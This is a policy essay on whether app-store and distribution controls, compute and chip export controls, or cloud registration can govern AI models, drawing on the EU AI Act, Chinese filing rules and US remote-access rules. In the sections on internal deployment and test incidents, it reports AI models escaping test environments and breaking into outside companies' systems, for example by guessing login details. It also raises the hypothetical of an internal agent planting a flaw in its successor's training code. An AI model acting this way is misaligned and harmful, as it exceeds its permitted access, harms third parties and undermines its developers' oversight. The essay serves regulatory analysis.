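| Stores interrupt all app use | 60% | 48% | 12% |
| 90% of app use and 70% of website use is interrupted | 75% | 22.5% | 52.5% |

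The stores in the second row are already strict, yet almost nine tenths of the chatbot's use continues. Perfect enforcement by the stores would stop only another 1.2% of use, while blocking the website would stop almost another 42%, even if a fair number of users got around the block. A regulator in this position should spend its next month on the website.

The effect of a block depends heavily on how many users move elsewhere, and few regulators know that number. The Korean figures count only users of the phone app, so someone who deleted the app and opened DeepSeek in a browser would look the same as someone who had stopped using it. A regulator could ask the provider for its total use by country across all channels, or commission a survey before and after the block. It would also need figures from a similar country without a block, since the decline in China shows how quickly interest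 in a new chatbot can fade without one.

### Casual and determined users

The average effect of a block also doesn't show which users stop. Suppose a chatbot has a million ordinary users and a thousand who want help with cyberattacks. If a block stops 80% of the first group and 5% of the second, total use falls by almost 80%, but 950 of the thousand who want help with cyberattacks still use the chatbot. Whether the block was worthwhile depends on the harm the government wanted to prevent.

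Removing an app with poor data protection from a store can protect privacy even though the removal is easy to get around, because many casual users will not bother. Each person who does not install the app is one fewer whose conversations end up on its servers, and the few enthusiasts who use a VPN make little difference. Removal can also reduce the number of people who use a chatbot that gives unreliable medical advice.

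Companion apps for children are a similar case. In November 2026 Apple removed the AI chatbot Talkie from its store worldwide (Seyfferth, 2026, *Apple entfernt den KI-Chatbot Talkie weltweit aus dem App Store*). ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had reported on its AI characters and children. A ten-year-old who finds apps by browsing the store will probably not come across Talkie there again, but a fifteen-year-old who has talked to the same character every night for months has a good reason to look for another way to reach it.

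Removing undressing apps from the stores should reduce the number of pupils who try one on impulse. But one persistent user can harm a whole class of schoolgirls with fake nudes, so a regulator would also have to act against websites and the people who make the pictures.

A government worried about confidential documents can restrict its own employees' use of an app directly. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices, and Taiwan and the Czech Republic barred public bodies from using it, according to Newsmax's *Governments Turn the Heat Up on DeepSeek* (2026). As an employer, a government can block the website on its network, inspect its devices and discipline staff who break the rule. This gives it much more control over those users than an app store has, and everyone else can still use the chatbot.

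Determined users matter most when the risk is cyberattacks or help with weapons. They can pay for a proxy, buy an account or run downloaded weights, and they may need the model for only a few days. A store ban could stop an impulsive amateur, but a government would be unwise to rely on it to stop anyone who had planned an attack.

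## AI use that never passes through a distribution channel

Some AI use would stay out of reach even if every app store, cloud platform and model repository enforced registration perfectly. A developer can run a model for its own staff, supply it to one customer under a private contract or connect it to the internet for a test without listing it anywhere. Armies and people who steal models can also use them without a listing.

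### Where the Chinese and European rules stop

China's filing duty covers only public services, so a company that uses its own model only internally does not have to file, even if the model can break into bank computers. Latham & Watkins expects the 2026 rules on human-like services to exempt internal and research tools too, because they have no public users.

The EU AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(8) (text published by activeMind.legal) exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service, but does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. A company still training its next chatbot would rely on this exemption. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A university that builds a small model to study how models learn to deceive would rely on that one.

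Publishing a model or its code can end this protection. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) points out that AI researchers routinely put their code and models on GitHub or Hugging Face alongside a paper, and argues that this can make them liable under the Act. A doctoral student who uploads a model might then have duties that a large company avoids by keeping a far more capable model in-house.

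### Recital 97 and a lab that keeps its model

Whether the company avoids those duties depends largely on recital 97. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot override an article.

Under recital 97, a general-purpose model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. According to the European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, this exception does not apply to models with systemic risk.

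Suppose a lab trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and never offers it to anyone outside the company. Its engineers use it only to write the company's code and train the next model.

In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memo for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) argues that a model needs access to code, data and computing power before it can automate research, and that connecting it to them makes it part of an AI system. Under the Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's own use in the Union. If engineers in a lab's Paris office can open its coding agent, the lab has probably put a system into service, and the model inside it counts as placed on the market.

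The exception for internal processes would not help this lab, because a model trained with more than 10^25 operations normally counts as having systemic risk. A smaller model might qualify, but the lab would have to show that the code the model wrote was not essential to its products, which would be difficult for a company that sells software.

The lab probably wouldn't qualify for the scientific exemption either. Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with product-oriented research, but the Act defines neither. Pistillo borrows a test from REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes controlled experiments using less than a tonne of a substance a year from work to develop a product or improve its production. By analogy, training a model to misbehave so that researchers can study it is scientific, while finding a way to use chips more efficiently in training is product-oriented. Pistillo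 acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect because pure science can also be done on a huge scale, as with CERN's particle collider. But a lab that trains a successor model it hopes to sell would fail the test because of its purpose, regardless of scale.

The lab's lawyers could still plausibly argue that the Act doesn't cover a model used only internally. Article 2 covers *systems* that a developer puts into service, but *models* only when a developer places them on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Only a recital equates internal use with market placement, and if a court found that the two conflicted, the definition would prevail. Pistillo replies that under the lawyers' reading, the Act would oddly cover internal systems built on weak models but omit those built on the most capable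 ones.

The case for covering the lab seems stronger. Kwon and Casper (2026) reach the same conclusion about most models that developers use internally in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Freshfields notes that the European Commission's guidelines also list internal use as an example of market placement, but the Commission's FAQ limits this to processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the Union.

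The lab's location could still keep it outside the Act. If all its engineers work in California, it has not put the system into service in the Union. The Act also covers foreign AI systems whose output people use in the Union, so it might apply if the lab sent the model's research results to a Paris office. But the Commission says the duties that begin during development, including notification, are for models intended for the market. A lab with no European staff and no plan to sell in Europe would probably have no duties to the Commission.

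### What can go wrong inside a developer

If the lab broke the rules, outsiders would be unlikely to notice. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators learn about released products from users, researchers, journalists and competitors, none of whom can see a model that only employees use.

Internal models can also be riskier than the public versions. According to Kwon and Casper, developers often use versions that comply with any request, because refusals hinder research. Some internal agents can change the company's code, start training runs and use other AI systems. An agent with those permissions could put a security flaw into the next model's training code, and the flaw could later reach the public in an app with a valid filing number. A social network could use an unreleased model to study its users' messages and emotional reactions and keep those users online longer, while they saw only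 their usual feed.

Pistillo describes the larger worry that if AI systems take over more of the design and training of their successors, capabilities may grow too fast for people to understand or control the results. This could begin well before a release, because the most capable models are often internal.

There is some evidence that developers already rely heavily on internal models. Kwon and Casper cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. That figure doesn't measure how much the models decide.

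### Tests that reached other companies' systems

In several incidents that developers disclosed in 2026, models reached the systems of outside organisations during tests, with no customer involved. The best known are the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face and the Claude models that entered three organisations' systems. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes two more. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had found information online and guessed login details that it believed were within the scope of the test.

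Removing Gemini from every app store would not have protected the three companies, because the model reached them over the internet while Google was testing it.

The Commission depended on the developers to learn what had happened. Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the July disclosures before the public heard, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Soares reports that OpenAI did not file a report on the RubyGems incident, though the Act required one. Both companies later volunteered documents on the other cases, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. It then sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. The AI Office's first requests to leading developers asked, among other things, whether they run models in environments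 the models cannot break out of.

Constantin also reports that lawyers think the research exemption puts testing beyond the Act. Their argument has a clear basis in Article 2(8), which exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market, and that there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that the duty to control systemic risks applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement.

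Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that this phrase refers to a temporary trial outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities. An unplanned escape fits that description poorly, even if it leads to an attack on a real company, so this exclusion is a weak answer to the lawyers.

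The Commission's better argument is still Article 55, because a duty to reduce the risks of *developing* a model would mean little if all development were exempt. This argument works best against a company testing a model it sells or intends to sell. If the company plans to keep the model to itself, the Commission would first have to win the argument about recital 97.

The Commission might then struggle to find a useful remedy. It can restrict a model's sale in Europe, but Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider could say it had shut that model down and moved to another. Pandit suggests that regulators could instead require limits on internet access until the developer had solved the safety problem. Unlike a sales ban, this would address the conditions of the test.

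### Private customers, armed forces, thieves and foreign users

A company can supply a model to another company under a private contract without listing it anywhere. In the EU, this still counts as placing the model on the market. China's filing duty generally does not apply unless the customer then offers the model to the public.

In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview privately to selected technology and cybersecurity companies. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that European authorities had very little insight into the model, although the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times. Only Britain's AI Security Institute had been able to test it directly. If an employee of one of these companies used such a model to break into a competitor's systems, or a criminal hijacked the employee's account, an app store would have no listing to refuse. But a private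 release can be safer than a public one, even though regulators see less of the model, because far fewer people have the chance to misuse it.

The Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of who operates them, according to the text on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* page. Such a system could mistake a civilian car for a military target and kill people without ever having appeared in a store.

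The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If an intelligence agency shares a face recognition system with local police, the police's ordinary use of it should come under the Act. But Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* notes that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice. Statewatch's *Cop out* says that the development of security AI remains largely hidden from the public, so outsiders may never learn that an agency has claimed the exclusion too broadly.

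A thief who copies a model's weights can run them without the developer's safeguards or records of use. If the thief uploads the files, repositories can delete the copies they find. But a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service would have more reason to keep the weights secret and use them for cyberattacks, so the main protection is to prevent the theft. The EU's code of practice requires developers to protect models against theft throughout their life cycle, according to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*.

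Large model files take time to copy, and a careful developer can slow theft further by limiting outgoing traffic. A closed model as large as Qwen3.8, at about 2.4 terabytes, would take a little over five hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, copying would take about 22 days, giving its security team much more time to notice.

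Models offered only abroad can also harm people in countries where nobody supplies them. A fraudster in another country could use such a model to imitate a grandson's voice in a phone call to a pensioner in Germany who has installed nothing. The EU AI Act's duties for model providers would not apply, because they cover only models supplied in the EU. The Act's rules on AI systems may apply if people use the system's output in the EU, but the authorities would still have to find the fraudster.

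China's rules differ on foreign providers. Latham & Watkins note that the Interim Measures expressly cover foreign providers who serve the public in China, while the newer rules on human-like services do not mention them and probably do not apply to them. A Chinese teenager who talks to a foreign companion chatbot through a VPN may therefore be using a service whose provider has no duty to file under the newer rules.

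### Whether developers have to release their models in the end

Much of this may matter less if developers eventually have to sell their models. Training is expensive and investors expect a return, so most companies will at some point offer access to customers, which brings them within reach of app stores and market regulators.

App store review may come too late to prevent harm. According to Pistillo, OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 six months before the public did. In that time, a developer could complete two 90-day training runs in a row. A model could therefore help build its successor, and that successor could help build another, before an app store reviewed any of them.

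A company can also earn money from a model without selling access to it. It could sell software the model writes, or use the model's research to improve a weaker public product. The company may prefer not to share the model if it provides a large enough advantage over competitors.

A later release gives regulators some information about earlier use. The EU's code of practice requires a developer's report on a model to describe how people have used it, including to develop other models. The AI Office could then ask about events from months earlier, although it could no longer prevent them.

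### Duties that apply before release

Some duties apply before a model is released. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to write a safety framework that takes into account the models they are developing or using, as well as those on sale. They must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The developer in the earlier example, whose training run lasts 90 days and whose notification is due by day 44, would have to confirm its framework by day 72, while still training the model. Signatories must also carry out short evaluations at set points during development.

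The framework describes only in general terms how the company handles risk. Kwon and Casper point out that the detailed report on a particular model is due when the developer places it on the market, so the AI Office may know a company's policy without knowing what its internal models can do.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, explicitly mention internal use and require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from it, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The table compares the two laws, as Kwon and Casper describe them, with the EU's code. The European incident deadlines come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

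| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about internal use | Safety framework; detailed model report only at market placement | Confidential risk summary every quarter | Confidential risk summary every quarter |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
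| How the authority learns who the developers are | Notification of large models under the AI Act | No registration | Disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, renewed every two years |

New York's disclosure statement is a form of registration that does not depend on distribution, because a developer has to identify itself even if no customer ever uses its model. But the statement does not reveal which models the developer runs internally or how capable they are, and the law applies only to models with some connection to the state.

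Both American laws also require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could mean ten engineers who rely on the model all day or a thousand who open it once a week. In Kwon and Casper's example, a developer assesses a model in January and retrains it every day in February. By March the model may be much more capable, but the developer decides for itself whether any one change was large enough to disclose. The quarterly summary does not include the underlying test results, so officials cannot check it independently.

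A bill introduced in Congress in September 2025 would give officials better evidence by letting the US Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. However, its ban on deployment without compliance would apply only when a model left the developer's custody, and officials would have to know which companies to ask.

Some developers have called for slower development. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that a pause is necessary so that safety research can catch up. Soares reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. Asked about the proposal, a Commission spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

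A compulsory pause on training would stop the lab in the recital 97 example from working on the successor, whether or not the lab planned to sell it. The pause would also need someone inside the lab to enforce it. An inspector with access to the lab's records could see that engineers had started a training run during the pause, which a quarterly summary might leave out.

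## Whether distribution control can replace hardware control

A government could accept that app stores never see internal models, private contracts or stolen weights if the harms it worries about come from products that millions of people use. It could then leave chips alone and rely on registration at the point of supply. The argument for this has five premises:

1. The harms that registration addresses come from wide use of a model.
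2. A model needs a few large distribution channels to reach wide use.
3. Governments can make those channels check registration.
4. Providers value the market more than anything they gain by evading the rules.
5. None of this depends on which chips trained the model, or how many.

### How well the premises hold

Some harms grow with the number of users, such as those from poor data protection or from companion chatbots for children. But a cyberattack takes only a few determined users, and the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face had no outside users.

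A provider's own website can reach as many people as an app store, which weakens the claim about large channels. As the example of the unregistered chatbot showed, a store ban may achieve little while the website stays open, so a regulator also has to involve web hosts or network operators. The claim is stronger for built-in phone features, because the phone maker is the only channel.

Apple now asks every developer in its Chinese store to fill out a form about AI, which is good evidence that governments can make app stores carry out checks. But Apple added the form almost four years after the duty to check took effect, and it refused a non-binding request from Berlin's data protection commissioner.

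Only some providers value the market enough to comply. Apple kept its AI features off Chinese iPhones until it had a filing, and Civitai rewrote its rules to keep its card payments. DeepSeek, however, told the Italian authorities that it had no plans to enter their market, while Italians kept using its website. Hobbyists who upload altered models for free have no sales to lose by not complying.

The last premise is the best reason to favor distribution control. A store can look up a filing number whether the developer used ten chips or 100,000, and better training methods do not make the lookup harder. This is true of China's rules but less true of the EU's notification duty, which depends on a threshold of 10^25 training operations and so has all the weaknesses of counting computing power.

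The argument for replacing hardware control with distribution control therefore holds for a consumer product whose provider wants to stay in the market and whose harm increases as more people use it. It does not justify dropping hardware control for models that can do serious harm with few or no users.

### What chips offer a regulator

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the fullest case for hardware control. It argues that four properties make compute, the computing power used to train and run models, easier to control than data, algorithms or finished models.

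Compute is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. By contrast, anyone with a file of model weights can copy it and pass the copy on while keeping the original. Compute is also quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed.

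The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the market for making advanced chips on behalf of other companies. It depends on machines that only one firm, ASML, produces. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing the graphics processors that data centres use.

Hardware controls can target AI chips for data centres without affecting ordinary computer users. Sastry and colleagues estimate that these chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

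A government can also act on chips before a model is trained, when there are no copies to find. Sastry and colleagues expect any system of AI regulation to include rules on deployment, but think such rules are inadequate alone. Running a single copy of a model takes so little hardware that a regulator cannot find every copy, particularly after a theft or a public release. The damage can also spread far beyond the place where someone uses the model, since one person who obtained a workable design for a dangerous virus could send it to anyone.

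Even the richest developers have to ration their chips. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, and a training run of 10^27 operations would have taken at least 200,000 of them.

### Getting more from the same chips

Hardware control weakens as developers learn to reach the same capability with fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale and compared each model's position with the compute used to train it. Their equation is

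*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *C* is the model's capability, *F* is the number of training operations, *k* is the benefit from extra compute and *b* is the quality of the training methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). With their central values, 0.297 and 0.168, the factor is about 6.

The estimate is very uncertain because *k* comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Depending on the family, the plausible range runs from 1, meaning no gain, to 50.

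The table applies the central estimate to a model that takes 10^25 operations today. The developer has 750 Nvidia H100 chips, about the most that a Chinese company can rent abroad without triggering a new American licensing rule. Each chip runs at 30% of its peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second and costs $5.60 an hour, following the assumptions in a similar calculation by Sastry and colleagues.

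| When training starts | Operations needed | Days on 750 chips | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^25 | 520 | $52 million |
| One year later | 1.7 × 10^24 | 87 | $8.7 million |
| Two years later | 2.8 × 10^23 | 14 | $1.5 million |

After one year, the run would take ten days at the top of the range, 50 times a year, and would still take 520 days at the bottom.

Recent disclosures from Anthropic suggest that thresholds can become outdated quickly. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. A legal threshold of 10^26 could therefore miss capable models. McCandlish said that relying on it had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic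 has recommended 10^25 instead. If Ho and colleagues' central estimate is right, this tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress.

On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) concluded in *backslashN's Shortform* that computing clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models. A reply pointed out that Anthropic had said "most", so its largest models may have used more.

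Other ways of measuring training have their own problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model tasks such as writing code. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives an example from his data. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on a general capability index, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. Lower loss is better, so a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored higher on the index.

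Still, chips matter to anyone who wants to stay ahead. As Sastry and colleagues note, better methods also help the developers with the most compute, so a small group may reach last year's standard while the leaders move further ahead. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A limit on a company's total stock of chips could therefore slow it down even if every training run stayed below the legal threshold.

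Small developers may also gain less than the table suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new training methods help little except in large runs. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test this and assumed the same rate of progress at every scale.

### Renting chips in another country

Export licences control where chips go, but people can use rented chips from anywhere. In the mid-2020s, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but could apparently rent them in other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers. Quartz (2026) describes the related question of whether Chinese firms had acquired restricted chips through overseas subsidiaries without the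 required licences.

A rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, has restricted such rentals since 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company headquartered in China or another listed country more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Suppliers are expected to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, and must treat a refusal to provide information as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

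The rule depends on the customer's nationality, so it does not stop a covert group in Lisbon with no Chinese parent company. A Chinese group could also try renting 700 chips from each of two data centres. The rule adds up capacity across linked data centres, but the two operators might not know about each other.

The legal basis is open to dispute too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS once advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, and supported a bill to give it that power. BIS now says that supplying Chinese companies this way has been illegal since 2023. A company challenging the rule could cite the agency's earlier advice.

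The United States has also loosened some of its export controls. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China and began considering applications case by case (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The November rule removed a control on model weight exports, which BIS had already decided not to enforce.

Sastry and colleagues note that developers who cannot get the best chips could use larger numbers of weaker ones, or link up gaming graphics cards. Training would be less efficient, but a determined group might accept that. Restrictions also give China a stronger reason to build a supply chain without American companies, and American licences would not cover the chips it produced. More exotic hardware seemed a distant threat in 2024, when Sastry and colleagues thought quantum computers poorly suited to training AI and optical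 computers mostly speculative.

### Four cases under both controls

| Case | Distribution control | Hardware control |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | Works well if the provider wants the market and the rules cover its website as well as its app | Can delay a large developer, but misses a chatbot built on a small or existing model |
| Foreign open-weight release | Can remove download pages and hosted versions, but not existing copies | Can slow the developer before training, but cannot recall the finished model |
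| Frontier model used only internally | Has no listing to refuse | Can reveal or prevent a large training run, but shows little about how staff use the model |
| Small covert group | Can close its accounts with model providers, but not stop it running its own copy | Misses small runs and chips the group already owns |

Distribution control is clearly better than hardware control for consumer chatbots, because officials can test the finished product and the provider has a business to protect. A chip licence would not affect a studio that builds a harmful companion app on another developer's model.

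How well a regulator can control a foreign open-weight model depends largely on the model's size. Just holding the weights of the large Qwen3.8 model would take at least 30 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so a regulator could watch the companies that rent out such equipment. Neither distribution control nor hardware control does much about a small image model on a home computer.

Only hardware control offers a way to find the internal model from outside the company. But the chips would not show whether engineers used the finished model to fix software or to design its successor, so the government would need an inspector inside the company to find out.

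The covert group may escape both controls. By the second year in the table, it could rent enough computing power for $1.5 million, or avoid that cost by using stolen or downloaded weights. Better security at AI companies and ordinary police work are more promising. Sastry and colleagues also suggest using the compute that governments can control to protect society from the risks of compute they cannot control, for instance by giving defenders more compute.

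Regulators can also correct mistakes faster with distribution control than with hardware control. A store can remove an app within a day, and restore it if the decision was wrong. Refusing a chip licence may prevent a harmful model or a useful one, and nobody can find out which, because a model that was never trained cannot be tested.

A regulator controlling hardware can start with a handful of chip makers and cloud companies at the top of the supply chain, whereas China's campaigns against AI misuse have had to deal with thousands of separate products. Tracing rented chips takes more work, because a data centre's customers may have customers of their own. Registration spreads its costs over many small developers, while chip controls cost a few large firms a great deal.

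### The arguments for regulating use and for acting before training

People who prefer to regulate use can point out that the same model helps one person summarise a contract and another write a fraudulent email. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that in most industries the law restricts harmful products and uses instead of rationing the inputs.

Supporters of distribution control draw their best evidence from small models. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures at a superhuman level after fewer than 10^23 training operations, one hundredth of the EU's threshold. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single chip. The add-on files used to make deepfakes take minutes to train at home. A compute threshold low enough to cover all of these would also cover many students and scientists. A rule that applies to the finished product can ban an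 undressing app regardless of how little compute went into it.

The best argument for acting before a model is trained is that nobody can repair or pay for some harms afterwards. A fine may deter a company from selling a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but no company could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic. Sastry and colleagues accept that penalties after the event are often preferable, and would reserve compute controls for risks this large.

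Faster AI development strengthens the argument. The research group METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If models speed up the work on their successors, a model may already have helped build the next one by the time it is checked at release. Dario Amodei has proposed that developers assess risks before each new training run, before internal use and before commercial release, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Kaplan suggests a waiting period before a developer uses a new frontier model to build the next one.

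Neither proposal requires a limit on chips, and both could work through inspectors and written reports if developers cooperated. Hardware control is useful when developers do not cooperate, because a government that tracks large clusters can find a company that has not reported its plans, and can cut off its chip supply if it refuses an inspection.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a model could cause irreparable harm before anyone outside the developer uses it. In 2026, models broke into other companies' systems during tests, although none of the incidents was a catastrophe. People who regard these incidents as ordinary security failures will probably be content with product rules, but those who expect much more capable models within a year or two have reason to want a control that takes effect earlier, even if it misses some cases.

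### Making cloud companies ask for registration

Cloud companies rent out chips for training and also run finished models for customers, so requiring them to train and host only registered models would control both hardware and distribution. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) examines three of the tasks involved: verifying a customer's identity, classifying what the customer's computing job does and adding up the compute.

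Suppose a developer wants to rent 5,000 H100s. Under the table's assumptions, its training run would pass 10^25 operations after 78 days. The cloud company can work this out from the number of chips and hours on the bill, without looking at the developer's data. Before renting out the chips, it could ask for proof that the developer had notified the regulator. In the EU, this would help the Commission find developers that had not notified it.

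After training, the same cloud company may run the model for the public. Sastry and colleagues explain that serving users produces constant internet traffic, while training mostly uses locally stored data, so the company could notice the change. It could then ask for the public service's registration number and refuse to run the service without one. This would close the biggest gap in app store control, because a chatbot removed from the app stores could no longer keep operating through its website, which also needs servers.

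Sastry and colleagues suggest a similar rule, under which a developer planning a large deployment would have to submit audit results before getting access to compute. Regulators would set the conditions and cloud companies would apply them. The companies would not decide who qualifies, because they make money by approving customers.

The American rule on remote access already has one feature of such a duty. It requires a licence when a company uses remote access to train or supply models for Chinese and other listed customers, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). But the rule is meant to keep computing power from those customers and does not involve registering the model.

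A cloud duty would share some weaknesses with the app store check. A customer could give the registration number of one model and run another. A developer could split its training between two cloud companies, though the regulator might notice if it compared their reports. Google and Alibaba are developers as well as cloud companies, so they would be checking themselves. To reach a lab that trains in its own data centre, the law would have to cover everyone who owns a large cluster and provide for outside inspections.

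The duty to register would also need a minimum size below which it does not apply, because researchers may alter and test dozens of models in a week, and registering each one would waste everyone's time. But any exemption large enough to cover a university would probably also cover a small covert group.

Foreign clouds are another problem. The United States can put conditions on data centres abroad because their operators want American chips, but most countries have no such leverage. They could require registration from cloud companies on their own territory and try to block services hosted elsewhere, but users could again get around the blocks with VPNs.

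### The risk of censorship

The more effective a duty on cloud providers was, the more harm a wrongful refusal would do. A developer whom Apple turns away can still open a website, but couldn't if every host had to refuse the same model. Making access to servers depend on China's filing procedure, with its lists of blocked keywords, could extend political review to research and internal tools, which the filing rules now exempt. It could also shut out foreign developers who have no local partner to file for them.

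Hardware control can exclude people even though it does not involve checking what their models produce. Under the American rule, a data centre would need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese hospital company that wanted to train a model to read cancer scans. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, but not medical systems. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls on particular groups of users can block harmless research and make people think the government is targeting them because of their background.

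Registration does not have to include permission. In the EU, a cloud company could confirm that the developer had notified the Commission, without anyone approving the model's answers. This would remove most of the risk of censorship, but a dangerous model could pass the check as easily as a safe one.

If the authority can refuse registration, the law could allow refusal only when a model fails specified safety tests, and require the authority to publish its reasons. Sastry and colleagues recommend comparable safeguards for compute controls, including limits on what regulators may demand and the right to go to court. That right does little good unless judges can overrule the government. Where they cannot, critics have good reason to want web hosting left out of the registration system, even if some unregistered chatbots stay online as a result.
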